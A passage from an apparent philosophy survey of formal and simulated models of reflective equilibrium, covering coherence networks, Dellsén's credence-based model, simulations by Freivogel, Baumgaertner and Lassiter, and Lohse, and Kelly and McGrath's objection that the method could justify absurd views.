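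Beisbart and colleagues object that this account formalizes coherence but does not distinguish commitments from theories. They raise the same objection to the model in *Computational models of ethical decision-making* (Yilmaz, Franco-Watkins and Kroecker, 2017), which applies the coherence approach to machine ethics. In their view, a model leaves out the core of reflective equilibrium if it has no separate theory to compare with the commitments.

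The objection is correct about the general definition. Nothing in the trolley network marks Let Die as a principle and Judge as a verdict, and the constraint between them works equally in both directions. The reasoner never holds her verdicts fixed while she looks for a better theory. She also gains nothing by explaining many verdicts with few principles, although Thagard's more detailed account of scientific explanation gives simplicity a role. A defender could reply that Goodman also let rules and inferences justify each other, and that someone who only wants to know which views fit together doesn't need to distinguish principles from verdicts.

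But without the distinction, it matters how many times somebody writes a principle down. *Connectionist Coherence and Moral Reasoning* (Guarini, 2003) gives the example of the principle that an action is right only if it maximizes happiness. Together with the facts of the case, this principle implies that Jack did wrong by breaking a promise. One can derive the narrower principle that breaking a promise is right only if it maximizes happiness, and link that to the verdict too. The verdict then has more positive constraints but no new support.

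Bailey (2003) replies in *Commentary on Guarini* that Thagard only compares positions within a given network, and need not hold that a larger network is more coherent than a smaller one. That answers part of the worry, but repetition can also change which position wins within a network. With *w* at 2.5, the 1985 position beats the 2008 position by 10.5 to 10. Adding a restatement of Let Die, with the same three constraints as the original, makes the 2008 position win by 15 to 13.5. The network's builder can leave out an exact duplicate, but deciding when a corollary counts as a separate principle is harder. In the Beisbart, Betz and Brun model, adding a redundant principle to a theory makes it less systematic.

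### Dellsén's Optimality Model

Dellsén's *Probabilifying Reflective Equilibrium* treats judgments and theories as different attitudes. Judgments are credences, meaning degrees of belief from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Credences can represent differences in confidence, which the Beisbart, Betz and Brun model leaves out. A reasoner either accepts a theory or does not. Accepting a claim means adopting a policy of using it as a premise in some context, such as trying to understand a subject.

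Dellsén shows that we cannot connect acceptance to credence simply by accepting every claim whose credence reaches some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.75, and a reasoner has a credence of 0.8 in each of two unrelated claims. She accepts both, but her credence that both are true is only 0.64, so she does not accept their conjunction. It is hard to see how anyone could use two claims as premises but refuse to use them together.

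He therefore compares comprehensive theories, each of which gives a complete answer to every question the reasoner has about the topic. In the Optimality Model, she is in reflective equilibrium when her credences obey the laws of probability and she accepts, or is prepared to accept, exactly what follows from the most probable comprehensive theory. Since everything she accepts comes from one consistent theory, her accepted claims cannot contradict each other, and she also accepts whatever they jointly imply.

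Suppose a reasoner has three questions about the trolley problem and the judge, and thinks that only four sets of answers are possible:

| Theory | May the judge have the innocent person executed? | May the bystander turn the trolley? | May the bystander push the large man? | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | No | No | No | 0.4 |
| T2 | No | Yes | No | 0.3 |
| T3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.2 |
| T4 | No | Yes | Yes | 0.1 |

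T1 is the most probable theory, so she accepts it and everything it implies, including that the bystander must not turn the trolley. But she thinks this claim is probably false. Her credence in it is only 0.4, and her credence that he may turn the trolley is 0.6, because the other three theories all permit it.

Dellsén regards this as a strength of the model. He holds that philosophers judge theories as wholes, and that someone who finds a theory plausible overall may "bite the bullet" and accept an implication that looks wrong by itself. Accepting the implication does not require her to believe it, and she should not raise her credence in it merely because she has accepted the theory, since that would conflict with the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence.

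She would not obviously do better by choosing the most probable answer to each question separately. Those answers are that the judge must not have the innocent person executed (0.8), that the bystander may turn the trolley (0.6) and that he must not push the large man (0.7). Together they make up T2, in which her credence is only 0.3.

Dellsén also allows a more cautious version, in which the best theory must be much more probable than any rival that denies the claim. Suppose "much more" means at least twice as probable. The best theory here has a probability of 0.4. Its leading rival on the switch is T2, at 0.3, so the reasoner takes no view on whether the bystander may turn the trolley. Its leading rival on the other two questions is T3, at 0.2, so she still accepts that the judge must not have the innocent person executed and that the bystander must not push the large man.

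His defense is more convincing for understanding than for action. A philosopher can learn a lot by exploring a theory she thinks is probably false. A bystander deciding whether to pull the switch has more reason to consult his credences. The standard theory of rational choice, which Dellsén cites as fitting well with his approach, also requires this. A machine that followed the model would need instructions on whether to report the claims it accepts or the claims to which it assigns a high probability.

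The result also depends on which questions the reasoner asks. Suppose she adds Thomson's case with the third option, in which the bystander can turn the trolley onto himself. T2, T3 and T4 all permit him to do so, but she is evenly divided about whether T1 should permit it. T1 then splits into two comprehensive theories with a credence of 0.2 each, and T2 becomes the most probable at 0.3. She now accepts that the bystander in the original case may turn the trolley, although she is no more confident of it than before. The definition makes theories comprehensive relative to the reasoner's own questions, so she could reverse a verdict just by considering another question.

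### The constraints, the credences and the steps between

Thagard's method starts only after somebody has supplied the constraints. His 1989 paper *Explanatory coherence* partly addresses this for science, with seven principles for deriving constraints from facts such as which hypothesis explains which evidence. His program ECHO applies the theory to historical disputes, such as the one between Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomy. Guarini reports that ECHO chose the correct theory every time with the same settings.

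Thagard extended the approach to ethics in *Ethical coherence* (1998). He combined four kinds of coherence: between principles and judgments, between hypotheses and evidence, between actions and goals, and between similar cases. His main example was Paul Bernardo, a Canadian who tortured and murdered two young women. Some longtime opponents of capital punishment felt Bernardo deserved to die, which conflicted with their other views. The network for this case contains moral principles about killing, the empirical question of whether executions prevent crime, and goals such as saving public money.

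Thagard admitted he had no algorithm for setting the weights. A strict follower of Kant might give the evidence about crime no weight, while a utilitarian might weigh only that evidence. Thagard hoped that discussion would lead people to a common set of constraints, which the program could then use to reach a conclusion they shared.

Guarini doubts that it would. Many different sets of weights would reproduce the verdicts people already agree on, but they could give different verdicts on the next case. In the trolley example, both *w* = 1.5 and *w* = 2.5 lead the reasoner to accept Judge and Footbridge, but they give opposite verdicts on Switch. Guarini adds that ethics has far fewer agreed verdicts to start from than the history of science.

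Bailey thinks the same problem arises in science, and that ethics has a further one. Deciding how much consequences should count against principles may itself be an ethical judgment. The program cannot use coherence to check that judgment, because somebody has to make it before the program can compute coherence.

Dellsén needs no separate weight for simplicity. He cites arguments from probability theory that, under plausible assumptions, simpler and more unified theories are also more probable. But the reasoner must then decide how much simplicity counts when setting credences, and the model allows any credences that obey the laws of probability. A reasoner who gave T2 a credence of 0.4 and T1 0.3 would also obey those laws, but would accept the opposite verdict about the switch.

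The model also lacks a method for repairing credences that break the laws of probability. Suppose our reasoner starts with a credence of 0.4 in T1 and 0.7 in the claim that the bystander may turn the trolley. Exactly one of these must be true, so the two credences should add up to 1. She could lower the second to 0.6, which gives the credences in the table above, and accept T1. Or she could lower her credence in T1 to 0.3, raise T2 to 0.4, and accept T2. Dellsén hopes that recent work on measuring how far credences depart from the laws will help. Brun, Betz and Beisbart point out that a working method would have to turn incoherent credences and inconsistent accepted claims into the end state he describes, and that somebody still needs to develop one.

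Dellsén does not require the reasoner to have thought of the comprehensive theories, and he suspects that no ethicist has ever formulated one for the whole of ethics. That is acceptable in a definition of the end state, but a machine would have to compare the theories. A hundred yes-or-no questions allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ sets of answers, as many as there are ways to accept or reject a hundred of Thagard's elements, and the machine would need some way to tell which set of answers was the most probable.

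## Simulated reasoners and whether they reach the same answer

In the trolley example, the same rules led a reasoner to Thomson's 1985 position or to her 2008 one, depending on the weights. In case C, the rules allowed two opposite answers even when the weights were fixed. Two groups of researchers have used computer simulations to find out how common such splits are.

In 2010, the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath distinguished two kinds of agreement. Intrapersonal convergence means that one reasoner with one starting point can reach only one result. Interpersonal convergence means that reasoners with different starting points reach the same result. Interpersonal convergence requires intrapersonal convergence, because if one starting point allows two results, even people who begin with identical views may disagree. Kelly and McGrath granted intrapersonal convergence for the sake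 of argument but denied that people with different starting points would agree. They added that one might well count this against the method, since a good method should eventually bring rational people who follow it perfectly to the same view.

### How one starting point can lead to several answers

A method is underdetermined when its rules and inputs allow more than one result. The simplest cause is a tie, as in case C.

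The order in which a reasoner considers things can also affect the answer, as it did in Thagard and Verbeurgt's simplest method. In *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, McPherson thinks such path dependence undermines wide reflective equilibrium. A reasoner could meet all the reasonable arguments about ethics in a vast number of orders, and he sees little reason to expect every order to lead to the same theory, or even to similar ones. If they don't, there may be no fact about what she would believe after considering all the arguments, only facts about what she would believe after considering them in a particular order.

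McPherson cites experiments in which people judged a pair of thought experiments differently depending on which they saw first. Professional philosophers do this too, and in one study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. One reply, also in the encyclopedia, is that wide equilibrium includes psychology, so a reasoner can learn about order effects and compensate for them. But she could know that order affects her verdicts and still not know what she would have thought without that effect.

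A method may also leave open how to respond to a conflict, as Goodman's does. In the Beisbart, Betz and Brun model, the reasoner compares all her options at each step and uses the achievement function to settle every conflict, so only ties are left open. The model can therefore show how much underdetermination remains when everything else is fixed.

### Agreement in the Beisbart, Betz and Brun model

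To measure this, Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, generated 13,000 random sets of five to eight arguments connecting seven sentences without content. For each set he drew two random groups of initial commitments, representing two reasoners who face the same question and arguments but start from different views. That gave him 26,000 starting points. All the reasoners had the weights from his trolley example (0.55, 0.35 and 0.10). When options tied, the program followed every branch.

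| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points that led to at least one full RE state | 13,621 | 52% of all starting points |
| Starting points that led to exactly one | 10,440 | 77% of those that led to any |
| Pairs in which each reasoner had exactly one | 2,444 | 19% of all pairs |
| Pairs in which both reasoners had the same one | 648 | 27% of the pairs in the row above |

Intrapersonal convergence is common but far from universal. Almost a quarter of the starting points that led to a full RE state led to more than one such state, as case C does. Two reasoners with different starting points agreed about a quarter of the time.

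Freivogel considers 27% agreement respectable for random arguments and random commitments. It is probably also better than chance. In a separate test, described below, a typical set of arguments allowed about 22 different full RE states. If all 22 were equally likely, two reasoners would agree less than 5% of the time. Some end points attract many more starting points than others, so the true chance level must be higher than that, but it is probably still below 27%.

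The table describes the model under favorable conditions. Freivogel picked weights for reaching full RE states, but 12,379 starting points still led to none, and he left them out of the comparisons. He argues that a reasoner who falls short of a full RE state still has room for improvement, so critics cannot blame the method for what she believes. This is fair if the question is whether people who apply the method successfully would agree, but someone about to use it would also want to know about the excluded half. The 648 agreeing pairs are 5% of all 13,000 pairs, although some of the excluded pairs may have agreed on a less than ideal position.

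Freivogel doubts that reasoners would agree more often on real topics than in the simulations. He expects that more sentences would lead to more ties, and that complete agreement would be even rarer with more than two reasoners.

### Whether reasoners move closer together

Because two people can agree on a great deal without holding exactly the same views, Freivogel also measured two weaker kinds of agreement, which the philosopher Folke Tersman distinguished in 1993. Two positions are compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. The more sentences they take the same view of, the more similar they are.

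For these tests, Freivogel used the 3,940 pairs in which both reasoners reached at least one full RE state. Some reasoners reached several such states, so there were 7,368 combinations to compare. The initial commitments were compatible in 7% of the combinations and the final commitments in 31%. Of the combinations that started out compatible, 83% stayed that way, and 27% of the incompatible ones became compatible.

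Part of the rise from 7% to 31% has nothing to do with the reasoners' views moving closer together. The model allows initial commitments that contradict each other indirectly, and an inconsistent position is incompatible with every other position. In a full RE state the commitments are always consistent, so some pairs became compatible just because each reasoner had removed the contradictions from her own views.

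More surprisingly, 17% of the compatible pairs became incompatible. According to Freivogel, this happens when only a complicated theory could cover both reasoners' commitments. Each reasoner prefers a simpler theory that covers her own commitments. The two simpler theories conflict, and each reasoner then adjusts her commitments to fit her theory.

To measure the similarity between two reasoners, Freivogel counted 2 points for each sentence that one accepts and the other rejects, and 1 point for each sentence on which only one has a view. He divided the total by twice the number of sentences and subtracted the result from 1. Thomson's positions of 1985 and 2008 contradict each other on two of the four trolley sentences, Switch and Let Die, so their similarity is 1 − 4/8, or 0.5.

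The average similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57. Reasoners who started close together tended to finish close together, and similarity increased slightly more among those who started furthest apart. But 0.57 is not much agreement, since two people who accepted or rejected every sentence by tossing a coin would average 0.5.

Freivogel repeated the tests with other weights. All the percentages below exclude reasoners who did not reach a full RE state.

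| Weights for account, systematicity, faithfulness | One result per starting point | Same result for both reasoners | Compatible before and after | Similarity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18%, 57% | 0.59, 0.67 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7%, 31% | 0.46, 0.57 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 5%, 31% | 0.53, 0.59 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 13%, 30% | 0.56, 0.57 |
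| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13%, 23% | 0.54, 0.55 |

He attributes the gains in agreement to systematicity. Reasoners that all favor simple theories with many implications have fewer theories to choose from, and so fewer ways to disagree. The top and bottom rows fit this explanation, since the reasoners agree most when systematicity has the most weight and least when it has the least weight.

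The rows between them suggest that faithfulness matters too. Systematicity has the same weight in the third and fourth rows, but as faithfulness rises from 0.10 to 0.25, the share of pairs with the same result falls from 31% to 24%. This is to be expected, because faithfulness ties each reasoner to the views she started with. How far reasoners agree depends partly on weights that somebody chose for them.

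### The "anything goes" objection

Some critics say that reflective equilibrium could justify almost any view. Freivogel separates two versions of this charge. The first, a worry raised by the philosopher Sem de Maagt, is that there might be as many equilibria as starting points. The second, discussed by Tersman and others, is that for every belief one equilibrium supports, another might support its negation equally well.

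To test both versions, Freivogel took 30 random sets of arguments and, for each, started a reasoner from every one of the 2,186 possible non-empty sets of commitments. A median of 870 starting points per set of arguments led to a full RE state, and these reached a median of only 22 different states. With the other weights in the table above, the median number of different states ranged from 16 to 55. De Maagt's worry clearly does not hold for this model.

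The simulations gave much stronger support to the other version of the charge. In all 30 sets of arguments, for every sentence, reasoners accepted it in some full RE state and accepted its negation in another.

The formulas explain why. Suppose a reasoner in the trolley example starts with the verdict that the bystander may push the large man, and also accepts the negation of Let Die, which that verdict implies. She can now adopt her verdict about pushing as her whole theory. The theory is a single principle that implies exactly what she already believes, and she has not had to change her mind, so she scores a perfect 1 and stops.

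The same reasoning works for any sentence that the arguments do not rule out by themselves. A reasoner who starts with that sentence and everything it implies can keep it. Seven sentences and their negations make 14 such one-principle theories, so up to 14 of the roughly 22 end points may be of this kind. The result therefore depends heavily on the perfect systematicity score that any single principle gets. With a formula that rewarded wider principles, reasoners might not be able to keep every isolated conviction so easily.

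Freivogel does not think the result damages reflective equilibrium, because the end points that contradict each other nearly always come from different starting points. Of the 30,879 starting points that led to a full RE state, only 8 allowed a single reasoner to end up accepting either any given sentence or its negation, depending on the branch. He also follows T. M. Scanlon and Tersman in holding that people who discover such disagreement should treat it as a reason to re-examine their own views. The model cannot show what would happen next, because it gives its reasoners no information about one another's views.

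### Ten agents who consider one case at a time

In Freivogel's simulations, every reasoner has access to all the sentences from the start. Philosophers more often meet a new case, find that it conflicts with a principle they hold, and have to decide how to respond. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulate this piecemeal process, which restores the choices of order and strategy that the Beisbart, Betz and Brun model removes.

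Each case is described by a string of yes-or-no answers to questions about its features. A rule has a center case and a tolerance, the largest share of features on which another case can differ from the center and still fall under the rule.

The trolley cases can illustrate this with four questions. Does the act save more people than it kills? Does the danger already exist? Would the plan work if the victim were not there? Does the agent avoid touching the victim? Turning the trolley at the switch gets the answers YYYY, and pushing the large man off the footbridge gets YYNN. Suppose the rule for permissible acts has YYYY at its center and a tolerance of 0.25, which allows one difference out of four. The rule permits turning the trolley and forbids pushing the man, because YYNN differs from the center in two answers.

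An agent takes up one case after another. She may have an intuition that she should accept the case, an intuition that she should reject it, or none. If she has none, or if her intuition agrees with the rule, she sorts the case as the rule requires. If they conflict, she has four options. Suppose she has already accepted turning the trolley, and now feels that pushing the man is permissible too:

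| Response | Effect |
|---|---|
| Change the center case | The center becomes YYNY or YYYN, and the rule now permits pushing |
| Change the tolerance | The tolerance rises to 0.5, and the rule now permits pushing |
| Suppress the intuition | The rule stays the same, and she rejects pushing |
| Postpone the case | She goes on to other cases and lets the rule decide when she comes back |

The rules centered on YYNY and YYYN both permit turning the trolley and pushing the man, but they give opposite verdicts on 6 of the 16 possible cases. An agent who picks one may later face conflicts that she would have avoided with the other.

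She may not change the rule in a way that overturns an earlier verdict, and no case can come back more than once. She therefore always finishes with a rule that agrees with all her verdicts, which is how Baumgaertner and Lassiter define equilibrium.

The simulations use ten agents, which do not communicate, and cases with five features. There are 32 cases and 128 rules, leaving aside rules that accept everything or nothing, so two agents that picked rules at random would match less than 1% of the time. Most agents use a favorite strategy, such as changing the center, at least 90% of the time. The others choose among the four strategies at random.

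When they started with different rules and had little else in common, the ten agents ended in nearly ten different equilibria. Starting with the same rule helped more than anything else, but often not enough. Baumgaertner and Lassiter found that groups did well only if their members shared five things:

1. the same starting rule
2. the same tendency to use each strategy
3. the same view of which features matter most when changing a rule
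4. the same proportion of cases about which they have intuitions
5. the same order of cases

Even then, the ten agents did not always all agree. An agent who changes the center 94% of the time uses each of the other strategies 2% of the time, and a few of these exceptions can lead her to a different answer from the others. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it would be extremely surprising if real people had all this in common.

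More intuitions led to more disagreement in every version of the simulation. Each intuition can conflict with the rule, and each conflict is another chance for two agents to respond differently. Intuitions are the evidence in this method, so one might have hoped that having more of them would reduce disagreement.

People's intuitions may be less random than this. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also ran versions in which agents had intuitions to accept only cases with a certain feature and to reject only cases without it. This brought the agents closer together when they had intuitions about at most a tenth of the cases. With more intuitions, it made no difference.

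Agents whose favorite strategy was to change the tolerance agreed with each other more than those who preferred to change the center, because they mostly kept the center they started with and had only a few tolerances to choose from. But the strategy can go badly wrong. After a run of intuitions to reject, an agent may lower her tolerance so far that her rule accepts nothing, not even its own center case.

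### Why the two groups judge the method differently

Freivogel calls his results good news for defenders of reflective equilibrium. Baumgaertner and Lassiter conclude that philosophers have underestimated how hard it is to reach a shared equilibrium. They warn against ranking their model against the Beisbart, Betz and Brun model, because the two describe different processes. Much of the contrast between the verdicts comes from what each group measured.

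Freivogel gave his reasoners different starting points, and they moved slightly closer together. In most of the results that Baumgaertner and Lassiter present, all the agents start with the same rule, so they cannot move any closer, and any change of rule could move them apart.

The two groups also count agreement differently. Baumgaertner and Lassiter count how many different rules the agents reach. Two rules with a tolerance of 0.2 whose centers differ in one feature agree on 24 of the 32 cases, but they count as two equilibria. When they measured how far apart the final rules were, they found that most were not close, even among agents who had started with the same rule and considered the cases in the same order, so the strict count does not fully explain the disagreement.

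Freivogel's reasoners might not do much better on the strict measure. If ten of them each reached one of 22 equally likely end points at random, they would reach about eight different ones on average. That number would be smaller if some end points were more likely than others, but all ten would still be very unlikely to reach the same one.

The models also differ in how their reasoners choose what to accept. Freivogel's reasoners compare all the available theories and prefer simple ones with many implications, which draws those with different commitments toward the same few theories. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents look for the smallest change that resolves the latest conflict, and they treat all rules that fit as equally good.

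The simulated agents also never reopen a verdict. Baumgaertner and Lassiter say that their simplifications favor the method, so real people should find a shared equilibrium even harder to reach. That is plausible for a single agent, who is guaranteed to finish because she can't reopen verdicts, but less plausible for a group. Two agents who disagree about an early case can never resolve the disagreement, while Goodman and Rawls would both let them revise their verdicts. Baumgaertner and Lassiter recognize that the rules that guarantee each agent an equilibrium also make a shared one less likely.

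### Agents who learn from each other

Philosophers read each other's papers, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspected that agents who communicate would agree more often. They tested this in a follow-up, which Brun, Betz and Beisbart summarize. Agents in a network tell their neighbors how they have classified a case, and each classification serves as a precedent. An agent whose intuition conflicts with her rule can use these precedents to break the tie. The denser the network, the more likely the group was to end with the same rule.

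Courts use precedent in a similar way. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suggest that philosophy does too, as when a teacher tells students which analysis of a thought experiment most people accept. Precedents do not remove path dependence, because the group's answer may depend on who classified a case first, and two groups that never met could settle on different rules. A programmer who wanted many copies of a machine to agree could connect them this way, but would have to decide whose verdicts come first.

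Tersman has proposed a different way to learn from others, which Brun, Betz and Beisbart also describe. He argues that a reasoner should not start from a verdict if people equally well placed to judge it disagree with her. Reasoners who follow this advice begin with fewer conflicting views and seem less likely to reach radically different equilibria.

In the trolley example this works well. Since people disagree about Switch, suppose the reasoner sets it aside and starts with only Judge and Footbridge. In the Beisbart, Betz and Brun model, she then adopts Let Die and accepts everything it implies, with a perfect score of 1. She reaches the same result with Freivogel's weights and with the weights of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10 that previously led her to the 1985 position.

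She also ends up with a firm view on the case she had set aside as too disputed to use. Someone who thinks the bystander is permitted to turn the trolley would object that she reached this view by ignoring the main evidence against her principle. Tersman concedes that removing judgments also leaves less evidence for choosing between theories, so a reasoner is more likely to face several equally good results.

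### Agreement on justice alone

People may not need to agree about everything. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls accepted that citizens of a free society will always hold different comprehensive doctrines, such as utilitarianism or a religious ethic. He hoped they could still reach an overlapping consensus, in which they share a political conception of justice, each for reasons from their own doctrine. He did not try to show that this consensus would form, but he assumed that each doctrine would have to support the shared conception.

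Lohse (2023) tests that assumption in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, using a variant of the Beisbart, Betz and Brun model. His pool has 17 sentences: 4 comprehensive doctrines, 12 everyday moral judgments and the political conception. The model randomly sets whether each doctrine implies, contradicts or has no bearing on each everyday judgment. The citizens start with random views on the everyday judgments only.

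With 17 sentences, there are about 129 million positions to compare at each step. Lohse's citizens therefore change only one sentence at a time, which he also thinks is closer to what real people can do. However, Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated four variants of the model and found that reasoners who changed one sentence at a time reached the global optimum less often as the pool of sentences grew. The largest pool they tested had only nine sentences. Lohse relies on an earlier test in which one-sentence changes did as well as larger ones if every argument had a single premise, and he uses only such arguments.

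He varied how the doctrines relate to the political conception and ran 70,000 simulations. Citizens accepted the conception in 34.7% of them on average. The table shows how this percentage changed with the number of doctrines that had each relation to the conception.

| Relation between doctrine and conception | Acceptance if no doctrine has it | Acceptance if all four have it |
|---|---|---|
| The doctrine implies the conception | 33.5% | 74.5% |
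| Neither implies or contradicts the other | 39.4% | 0% |
| They contradict each other | about 40% | 0% |
| The conception implies the doctrine | 49.8% | 0% |
| At least one of them must be true | 10.8% | 100% |

The last two relations are there for completeness, and Lohse could not think of a real doctrine and conception that have either. Of the other three, only support from the doctrines made acceptance more likely, as Rawls assumed, and that support had to be widespread. When two doctrines implied the conception and the other two were neutral, citizens accepted it in 32.7% of the simulations. Even when all four supported it, about a quarter did not accept it, probably because many citizens end with a theory made of everyday judgments and adopt no doctrine.

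The result for neutral doctrines follows from the simulation's design. No citizen starts with a view on justice, and no everyday judgment is connected to it, so a citizen can come to accept the conception only through a doctrine. Lohse notes this and suggests adding judgments about political questions, which could give citizens a reason to accept the conception on its own merits. He also suggests adding rival conceptions, which would probably make agreement harder.

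Lohse's study shows that the outcome depends heavily on who writes the arguments. The citizens had the same weights and the same kinds of starting views throughout, but acceptance ranged from 0% to 100% depending on how he linked doctrines to justice. In a real dispute, people would disagree about those links as well. For example, a utilitarian and her critics may not agree on whether utilitarianism implies equal basic rights.

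### Accepting more than one answer

Freivogel concludes that it is unreasonable to demand a unique answer. On his pluralist reading, several conflicting positions can be justified, as Elgin and Rechnitzer had already argued. He finds support in the philosopher Michael DePaul, who expected wide reflective equilibrium to lead people to a small number of significantly different moral views. Freivogel proposes that anyone who reports an equilibrium should also report the sentences, arguments, initial commitments and weights that led to it.

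Critics reply that a method with several answers cannot tell anyone what to believe or help settle disputes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Scanlon's answer. He does not accept that every careful search for equilibrium ends in a justified view. When two people reach different results, each should look for where their reasoning diverged and ask whether one of them made a better decision there. If neither did, both views may be equally justified. Scanlon does not consider this relativism, because judging that two views have equal support can be as objective as judging that one has more.

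This works best when the reasoners started from different views or had different weights, because they can then compare those choices and argue about them. An explicit procedure makes this easier by recording the choices. A pluralist can also point out that the procedure still excludes a lot. In Freivogel's test, hundreds of starting points led to about 22 end points, and a single starting point almost never left every sentence open.

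Ties are harder to deal with. The two runs of case C diverge only at a random choice. Neither reasoner made the better decision, so Scanlon's comparison would reveal nothing to correct. A program could list both answers, but if it had to act on one, somebody would need to add a rule for choosing.

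## Whether equilibrium is a reason to believe the result

Even when the rules lead a reasoner to a single answer, she can ask whether she has any reason to believe it. Freivogel's simulated reasoners moved slightly closer together, but agreement would not settle the question, because people can share a mistake. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Kelly and McGrath argue that someone could follow the method perfectly and still end up with an unjustified view.

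### The random killer

Kelly and McGrath are concerned with subjects that contain truths not of our own making. Many philosophers think ethics is such a subject. Kelly and McGrath imagine someone whose considered judgments include the judgment that morality requires killing people at random. Their argument has five steps:

1. Moral truths do not depend on what anybody thinks.
2. Someone could judge that morality requires random killing, and this could meet all of Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment.
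3. He could then follow the method without a mistake and still hold that judgment at the end.
4. He would not be justified in believing it.
5. So following the method perfectly is not enough to justify a belief.

Without step 1, one could easily reply that moral truth for each person is whatever he would accept in equilibrium, which would make the killer right by definition.

Step 2 relies on Rawls's mature conditions restricting only the judge's state of mind, not the content of the judgment. The killer can be calm, well informed and confident, and have nothing to gain. Rawls's 1951 conditions might have excluded him, because they required other competent judges to agree, but *A Theory of Justice* has no such test. For readers who think content is the wrong thing to object to, McPherson adds a case that is arbitrary in its form. Someone might judge, confidently and stably, that pain is bad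 unless it happens on a future Tuesday.

Step 3 is the obvious step to dispute, because wide equilibrium requires the killer to consider every reasonable argument against his view, and one of them might change his mind. McPherson replies that a compelling argument may not persuade the person who hears it. Some people believe that a coin is due to land tails after a run of heads (the gambler's fallacy), and they may keep believing it after hearing the correct reasoning. McPherson says that as a teenager he lost money to a friend over the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about three doors, after the friend had clearly explained the answer.

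In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) are more optimistic. Someone who accepts probability theory has a reason within his own equilibrium to give up the gambler's fallacy, and many people have done so. But no background theory in ethics is as widely accepted as probability theory, and the killer might reject any theory that condemned him.

Some defenders would rather deny step 4. Justification does not guarantee truth, and a detective with misleading evidence can reasonably suspect the wrong person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar view about equilibrium, that people with radically different starting beliefs may not be unreasonable in reaching equilibria that look perverse to us. But unlike the detective, the killer has no evidence, only his conviction and the other views that fit it.

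The encyclopedia also compares him to a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism, whose findings are unreasonable although he seems to follow scientific procedure. The comparison is meant to defend the method, since nobody blames scientific procedure for the creationist's findings. But it also supports Kelly and McGrath, because following the procedure did not make those findings reasonable.

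### Stricter conditions on the starting judgments

One could try to exclude the killer's judgment at the start. A mild filter would remove judgments that are inconsistent or depend on factual errors. His judgment would pass, since it is consistent with his other beliefs and he need not be wrong about any facts. A strict filter would admit only judgments that the reasoner is justified in holding. That would exclude the killer's judgment, but someone would have to know before the procedure began which moral judgments are justified, and the procedure was supposed to establish that. Philosophers would still need to explain how anyone recognizes a justified moral judgment.

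Filters that look neutral can also remove good evidence. Rawls excluded judgments from people who stand to gain from the answer. As McPherson points out, following Kelly and McGrath, this means discounting what oppressed people think about oppression. Rawls also excluded judgments people make when upset, though someone might be upset because she has noticed an injustice. Daniels objected that this exclusion takes a side on moral questions.

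*Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues, in reply to Kelly and McGrath, that the method can secure reasonable commitments without a strong external filter and is more plausible without Rawls's weak one. The usual reason for rejecting both is that people should decide what counts as justified during the process, when they can consider all the relevant theories.

McPherson borrows a reply from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. The method already requires consistency, whether or not the reasoner cares about it, even though consistency is itself a philosophical standard that people have disputed. Defenders therefore need to explain why the method can impose that standard but can't reject the judgment about future Tuesdays.

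### Reshuffled prejudices

The philosopher Richard Brandt had objected more generally in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that the moral beliefs a person holds more strongly are more credible. In 1985 he wrote that the method seems to be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Critics often put a similar point as "garbage in, garbage out".

We can test this with the seven-sentence example from the Beisbart, Betz and Brun model. The sentences have no content, so we can read s2 as the principle that one must kill at random, and s1 as an ordinary moral principle that conflicts with it. As before, a reasoner who starts with s2 and the three verdicts s3, s4 and s5 gives up s2 and adopts s1, so he no longer believes that one must kill at random. Three of his six final commitments are new.

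But if he starts with s2 and the five views that follow from it, he scores a perfect 1 and changes nothing, like the reasoner who started from the verdict that the bystander may push the large man. The rules and weights are the same in both runs, but he gives up the killing principle only if he also starts with enough ordinary judgments that conflict with it. Brandt's complaint is therefore too strong in general, but it is correct about people whose prejudices already form a system.

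A related objection is that the method asks for changes only when a person's views would otherwise be inconsistent or incoherent. Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, finds it plausible that philosophers moved from narrow to wide equilibrium partly to avoid the charge of conservatism. Beisbart and Brun agree that background theories can force large revisions, and add that goals such as simplicity and precision can too. The model supports their claim about simplicity. In case C, the reasoner's initial commitments were consistent, but she still gave up two of the five because this allowed a simpler theory.

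Rewarding simplicity does not specifically remove prejudices, though. Beisbart and Brun's own example of a judgment shaped by a bad tradition is the claim that animals have no moral standing. This principle is very simple and has many implications, so a method that rewards simplicity might well favor it.

They also deny that respecting one's initial commitments means changing as few of them as possible. As in Baumberger and Brun's account, the reasoner only has to avoid changing the subject, which is a looser requirement than the model's measure of faithfulness. This requirement doesn't exclude the killer, because he has held his view from the start and so hasn't changed the subject. To exclude him on the grounds that a theory demanding random killing is not about morality at all, somebody would have to decide independently what a moral theory may contain.

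Finally, Beisbart and Brun note that the process may not reach equilibrium from bad starting points, in which case the method justifies nothing. That helps with confused reasoners, but the killer's views are not confused.

### Credibility from outside the system

Most philosophers interpret reflective equilibrium (RE) as a form of coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they support one another. The standard objection is that a good novel is also coherent, but that doesn't make it true. Beisbart and Brun respond by giving up coherentism and requiring some of the final commitments to have independent credibility, meaning credibility that does not come from their fit with the rest. Fit can then increase that credibility. Goodman had already said in 1952 that coherence can't create credibility out of nothing.

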